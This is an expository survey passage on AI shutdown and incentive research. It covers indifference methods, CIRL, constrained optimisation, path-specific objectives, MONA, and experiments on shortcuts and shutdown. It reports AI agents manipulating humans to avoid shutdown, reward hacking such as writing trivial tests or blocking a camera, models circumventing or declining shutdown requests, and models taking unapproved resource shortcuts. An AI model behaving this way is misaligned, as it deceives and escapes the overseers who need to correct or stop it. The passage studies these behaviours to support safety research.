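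In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the agent's objective is to maximize the human's utility, but it isn't told what that utility is and must learn it by watching the human. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that such an agent has an incentive to follow a human whose instructions are always optimal. The agent may ignore a less rational human, or any human if it starts with mistaken beliefs about what people want.

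The new method, constrained optimisation, maximises whatever reward the designer likes, but only over policies that meet the three conditions.

| Method | What it needs in order to succeed | What it then guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Acting as if no request will come leaves the human vigilant and obedience possible; every policy is cautious; under every policy, either instruction may arrive | Weak shutdown instructability |
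| Causal indifference | The policy it selects leaves the human vigilant and is cautious; some obedient policy exists | Shutdown instructability |
| CIRL | The agent learns the human's values before it must respond, knows what the human has observed and controls its own shutdown; the human never requests shutdown needlessly | Shutdown alignment |
| Constrained optimisation | Some policy meets all three conditions, and the agent can tell which policies do | Shutdown instructability |

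Both indifference methods make the agent indifferent to the shutdown instruction, but they don't ensure vigilance. They assume it, relying on the agent's indifference to leave the human's judgement intact.

Example 25 in *Human Control* shows how that can fail. Half of the users want the agent to keep running ($L=1$) and half want it to stop ($L=0$). A manipulative first action ($D_1=1$) earns the agent a bonus only if no shutdown request follows. Both kinds of indifferent agent take this action because it raises their reward when no request comes, even though neither gets credit for making a request less likely. Some users who want the agent to stop then don't ask it to, so it keeps running even though it obeys every shutdown request.

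The paper puts the human's expected utility at −1/4, but the formulas printed in its figure don't give that number. They set $H = L \land (D_1 \lor \epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a fair coin flip, $S = H$ and $U = S(3L-4)$. With these formulas, manipulated users ask for shutdown exactly when they want it, contrary to the description, and the average is −1/2. Carey's thesis reprints the figure unchanged. Two swaps seem to recover the intended example: $H = L \lor (D_1 \land \epsilon)$ and $U = S(4L-3)$. Users who want the agent running then get 1. Of those who want it to stop, half succeed and get 0, while the other half fail to ask and get −3. The average is

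$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{4}(0) + \tfrac{1}{4}(-3) = -\tfrac{1}{4}$$

Without the manipulation it would be 1/2. The agent has no instrumental control incentive over the instruction but still manipulates the human, as a side effect of something else that benefits it. In the terms of path-specific objectives, the human's judgement is not stable.

In Example 26, a CIRL agent gains from manipulating a person. The manipulation shifts the person's answers, and the agent relies on its prior beliefs about the shift to decode them. If those beliefs are wrong, it acts against the person's real preference. The paper gives the resulting expected utility as −2/3, but the printed formula gives 0, though any smaller gain from manipulating would make it negative. An agent that didn't manipulate the person and did as it was told would get 2/3.

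### The human's true utility

Constrained optimisation succeeds almost by definition, but its inputs are hard to obtain. Vigilance and caution both refer to $U$, the human's true utility, which a designer doesn't have. A designer who had it could build an agent to maximise it, and would have much less use for an off-switch. Soares and colleagues wanted corrigibility as a protection against mistakes in the utility function, and a method that needs the correct function as an input can't provide that protection.

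Carey and Everitt raise this objection themselves and reply that the definition gives designers a target, which existing methods may come close to without full knowledge of anyone's values. To support vigilance, AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan in front of the human, designers could train the agent to explain the consequences of its plans, and interpretability tools, which examine a system's internal workings, could help detect lies. To support caution, designers could penalise actions with large or irreversible effects. Obedience doesn't depend on the human's values, but it requires a definition of shutdown, which is hard to give for a system that runs an electricity network or has handed its work to other agents.

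They expect some of these methods to fall short, because the definition requires vigilance with probability 1. The proof of Proposition 6 gives an idea of how much harm could result from falling slightly short. Suppose an agent is obedient and cautious, the human's vigilance lapses with probability $p$, and letting the agent run can never leave the human more than $B$ worse off than stopping it. The human's expected utility is then at least $-pB$. A lapse rate of one in a thousand hardly matters if the worst a chatbot can do is waste an afternoon, but the same rate guarantees very little for a system that could do catastrophic damage, and such systems are the main reason to want a reliable off-switch.

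Even an agent that meets the definition exactly can manipulate people in some ways. It can't use threats, deception or silence to avoid a shutdown that the human ought to request. But it can manipulate the human's mood, preferences or instructions about anything other than shutdown, as long as it does enough good to be worth keeping on. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent cures cancer while manipulating the human into giving it more computing power. Such an agent could even manipulate someone into being vigilant. Soares and colleagues' second criterion, which forbids trying to manipulate the programmers, would rule out all of this. But because that criterion concerns what an agent is trying to do, formalising it would probably require a definition of intent.

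## What experiments have shown

Only one of the two proposals, path-specific objectives, came with experiments. Besides the barging example, Farquhar and colleagues trained recommender systems in a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built for their work on context swapping.

### The recommender simulation

The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a small neural network picks an article type for each active user. The user's probability of clicking depends on their current interest in that type. When a user clicks, the network receives a reward of 1 and users of the same type become more likely to return. Users also become slightly more interested in the type of article they were just shown, whether or not they click.

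A population of these networks trains across 20 environments for 2,000 steps. Every ten steps, copies of the best networks replace the worst. This selection favours networks whose users have become easy to predict, even if no network was optimising for this. The path-specific versions therefore change the score used to select networks. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate but their loyalty as robust, because a service may fairly try to keep its users by serving them well.

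The group tested all three ways of filling in the delicate state. The fixed version scored networks as if users still had their original interests. The state baseline scored them as if each user's preference for their favourite type of article grew slightly stronger at every step. The policy baseline simulated how interests would have changed under random recommendations.

Over 100 random seeds, all three baselines slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the policy baseline doing marginally better than the others. Accuracy barely fell. As intended, loyalty changed about as much as it did without the method. Training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping looked better at first, because it slowed learning, but it eventually made the networks more accurate and the drift worse.

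None of the versions stopped the drift, and preferences drifted even when the system picked articles at random. A random recommender has no incentives, but every article it shows can still shift a reader's interests. An accurate recommender shifts them more because it keeps showing people the same topics. Users' preferences in this simulation are therefore not stable in the sense the method requires. A path-specific objective removes the extra drift that comes from rewarding influence, but not the drift that comes from recommending accurately.

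Farquhar and colleagues could not say how much harm the remaining drift in users' preferences did, because they had no account of what those preferences ought to be. Unlike the designers of a real recommender, they also knew the rule by which users' interests change, because it was part of the simulation.

### MONA: removing incentives over later steps

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) applied the same graphical test to reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They focused on hacks that take several steps, such as weakening a check now to exploit it later. An overseer may not recognise the first step as part of a hack.

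Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it, so it also reinforces actions that set up a later hack. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", credits an action only with its immediate reward $r^I$ and an approval score $r^A$:

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

The approval score is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. It must not depend on what the action turns out to cause.

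Under MONA, the only utility nodes in the causal influence diagram for a single action are the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. Later states and rewards lead to neither, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive over them, though under ordinary reinforcement learning it has one over all of them. With a path-specific objective, designers must choose which variable to protect, whereas MONA covers everything after the current step. But a MONA agent learns to plan ahead only as far as the overseer's approval guides it. The recommender that learns from a frozen model of its users' preferences, which Farquhar and colleagues classed as a path-specific objective in 2022, is also a special case of MONA.

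In the test-writing experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score was the fraction of the tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers used 649 of their 1,149 problems for training and ran each method with ten random seeds. Because Gemini could already program well, they told it to act as a "bad programmer" so that it had room to improve.

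Both methods used the same scores, but ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the tests with the score that the code later earned, so writing easy tests increased the agent's reward. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list, and its code returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. It earned a lower measured reward than the ordinary agent but did better on held-out tests that neither agent had written.

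The camera experiment uses a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, for up to 50 steps. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent is meant to push in only one. But the agent can hack the reward by blocking the camera's view with a box and then pushing both boxes in. For the approval score, the researchers worked out how a well-behaved agent would value each position, sometimes adding noise to imitate a fallible overseer. The fully myopic agent did not learn to block the camera. The agent hacked the reward more often as the researchers let it optimise over more steps.

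Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took exact rates from the data released for a version with neural networks.

| Training | Hacks the reward | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues also used MONA to train an agent that always hacked, and the agent stopped hacking. This suggests that MONA does not work only by keeping an agent from discovering the hack. In a third experiment, on loan decisions, ordinary training taught a model to pass on forbidden information in disguised form, and MONA did not.

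The ideal approval in the camera experiment came from a policy that already solved the task as intended, which no real overseer could supply. Heath replaced it with approval learned from examples. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may not have learned enough to hack or to behave as intended.

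MONA does not prevent hacks that fit in a single step. In the test-writing task, an agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The approval score also remains a utility node, so the agent has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives it. If approval depends on outcomes, multi-step hacks can return, as happened when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how well a frozen copy of the model finished the task. They advised against training the systems of the time with MONA because the risks were still limited and the method can reduce performance, since an agent may never learn a good strategy that its overseer cannot recognise as good. They recommended better monitoring first.

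### Shortcuts in current models

The researchers chose the training objective in these experiments, so they could draw the diagram. Outside researchers studying commercial models usually have to change the situation and watch what the model does.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team's cloud budget is running out, and the agent can take credits from another team without the required approval. Each task came in eight versions, and each model tried every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 5.1% of runs, and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases.

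Two of the versions permit the shortcut, but it helps complete the task in only one of them. Models took the shortcut 7.6 percentage points less often when it was useless. Based on the published differences, they took it in about 17 of 210 runs when it was useful and 1 of 210 when it was not. Since both versions permitted the shortcut, the comparison suggests that models took it partly because it helped.

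That is weaker than an instrumental control incentive. The official procedure also worked in both versions, so an agent whose utility depended only on finishing the task could achieve maximum utility without the shortcut. Under the working group's definition, it would then have no incentive. A closer match is the version in which the shortcut was forbidden but the official procedure was blocked, leaving no other way to finish. Models took the shortcut in 37 of 210 of these runs, compared with 4 of 210 when the official procedure worked. They still declined the shortcut, or failed to take it, in more than four-fifths of the runs with the procedure blocked. Telling them that the task was critical did not change the rate.

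### Shutdown tests

The best-known shutdown experiment is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. Several models got around the script and carried on. Explicitly telling the models to allow the shutdown almost ended this behaviour in some of them, but not in Grok 4.

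Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives four reasons not to treat this result as strong evidence that dangerous systems would resist shutdown. First, nothing harmful would have happened if the models had kept working. Second, the evidence comes from one study of one task. Third, once the instructions were explicit, most of the resistance came from a single model. Fourth, when researchers at Google DeepMind told three models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared. The last reason weakens the evidence most, because it suggests that the models misunderstood what they should do rather than understood and refused.

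*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger test that addresses some of these doubts. It cut off recordings of AI agents at work, added a shutdown request and recorded what a model did next. The recordings covered 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software bugs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' conversations with coding agents). With seven models, six kinds of request and ten cut-off points, there were 63,000 trials. Models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator.

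They failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on the software bugs, 1.4% on the developers' conversations and 3.6% on the command-line tasks. Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks without the signature system. In another test, they hid fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the agent read during its task. The right response was to carry on. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

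| Model | Did not comply, with signatures | Did not comply, without signatures | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

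Much of the apparent resistance to unsigned requests may therefore be doubt about who is asking. But doubt does not explain all of it. On SWE-chat, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and learned that it was genuine. These cases made up less than 1% of all SWE-chat trials. Some models said they wanted to finish or submit their work first.

Both shutdown experiments measure obedience only partially. The formal definition concerns what the agent does if someone sets the request to "stop". ShutdownMod comes close to this because the researchers insert the request themselves, but they count a reply that agrees to stop as a stop and don't check whether anything keeps running. Schlatter and colleagues' test does show whether a model interferes with the shutdown itself, but it measures obedience only in the runs where the model was explicitly instructed to let the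 shutdown go ahead.

Neither test measures vigilance, because no human has to decide whether to request shutdown. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never making the request would get a perfect score. The tests also don't measure caution, which would require knowing how well off the human is after the agent stops. An agent that stopped promptly would pass even if it was halfway through moving a company's only copy of its data.

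### Whether models act on their incentives

The working group's proofs about incentives assume that the agent is optimal for its objective. If a trained model mostly follows habits that have little to do with reward, changing the reward may not change its behaviour much.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks its training rewards. They took earlier and later versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that did not include safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader (the automated process that scores the model) rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained the other on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete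 only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The later version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. More reinforcement learning had made the model behave more like the reward-maximising agent in the diagrams, at least on this task.

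This makes the analysis of incentives more relevant but also complicates the remedy. The documents changed only what the model believed about the reward. A model that responds to such beliefs could keep influencing a delicate state after its designers stopped rewarding it for doing so, if it had not learned that the reward had changed.

### Why there are so few experiments

By 2024 only a handful of researchers had tried the group's ideas in practical experiments. Carey suggests that one reason is how much designers need to know. To give a recommender a path-specific objective, they need either the system's own causal model of how it affects users' preferences or data on how those preferences change naturally. Most advanced systems don't use explicit causal models, and data about users can be expensive. Farquhar and colleagues add that beliefs are hard to observe, that it is often unclear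 how to divide the real world into variables, and that deciding which variables are delicate is an ethical choice.

Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that can achieve its goals across a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. Very capable systems might therefore already contain the causal model that designers need.

Carey sees two problems with relying on this. Real systems cannot adapt to every possible change, so the theorem does not guarantee that they have a full causal model. And even if a system has one, it may be spread across thousands or millions of numerical weights, where designers can't easily read or change it. Carey proposes checking whether advanced systems contain such models, as researchers had begun to do with systems that play chess and Othello, and finding ways to extract them.

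The diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is, which a developer would also want to know when deciding whether a safer objective is worth its drawbacks. Measuring that strength would again require a good simulator or access to the system's own causal model.
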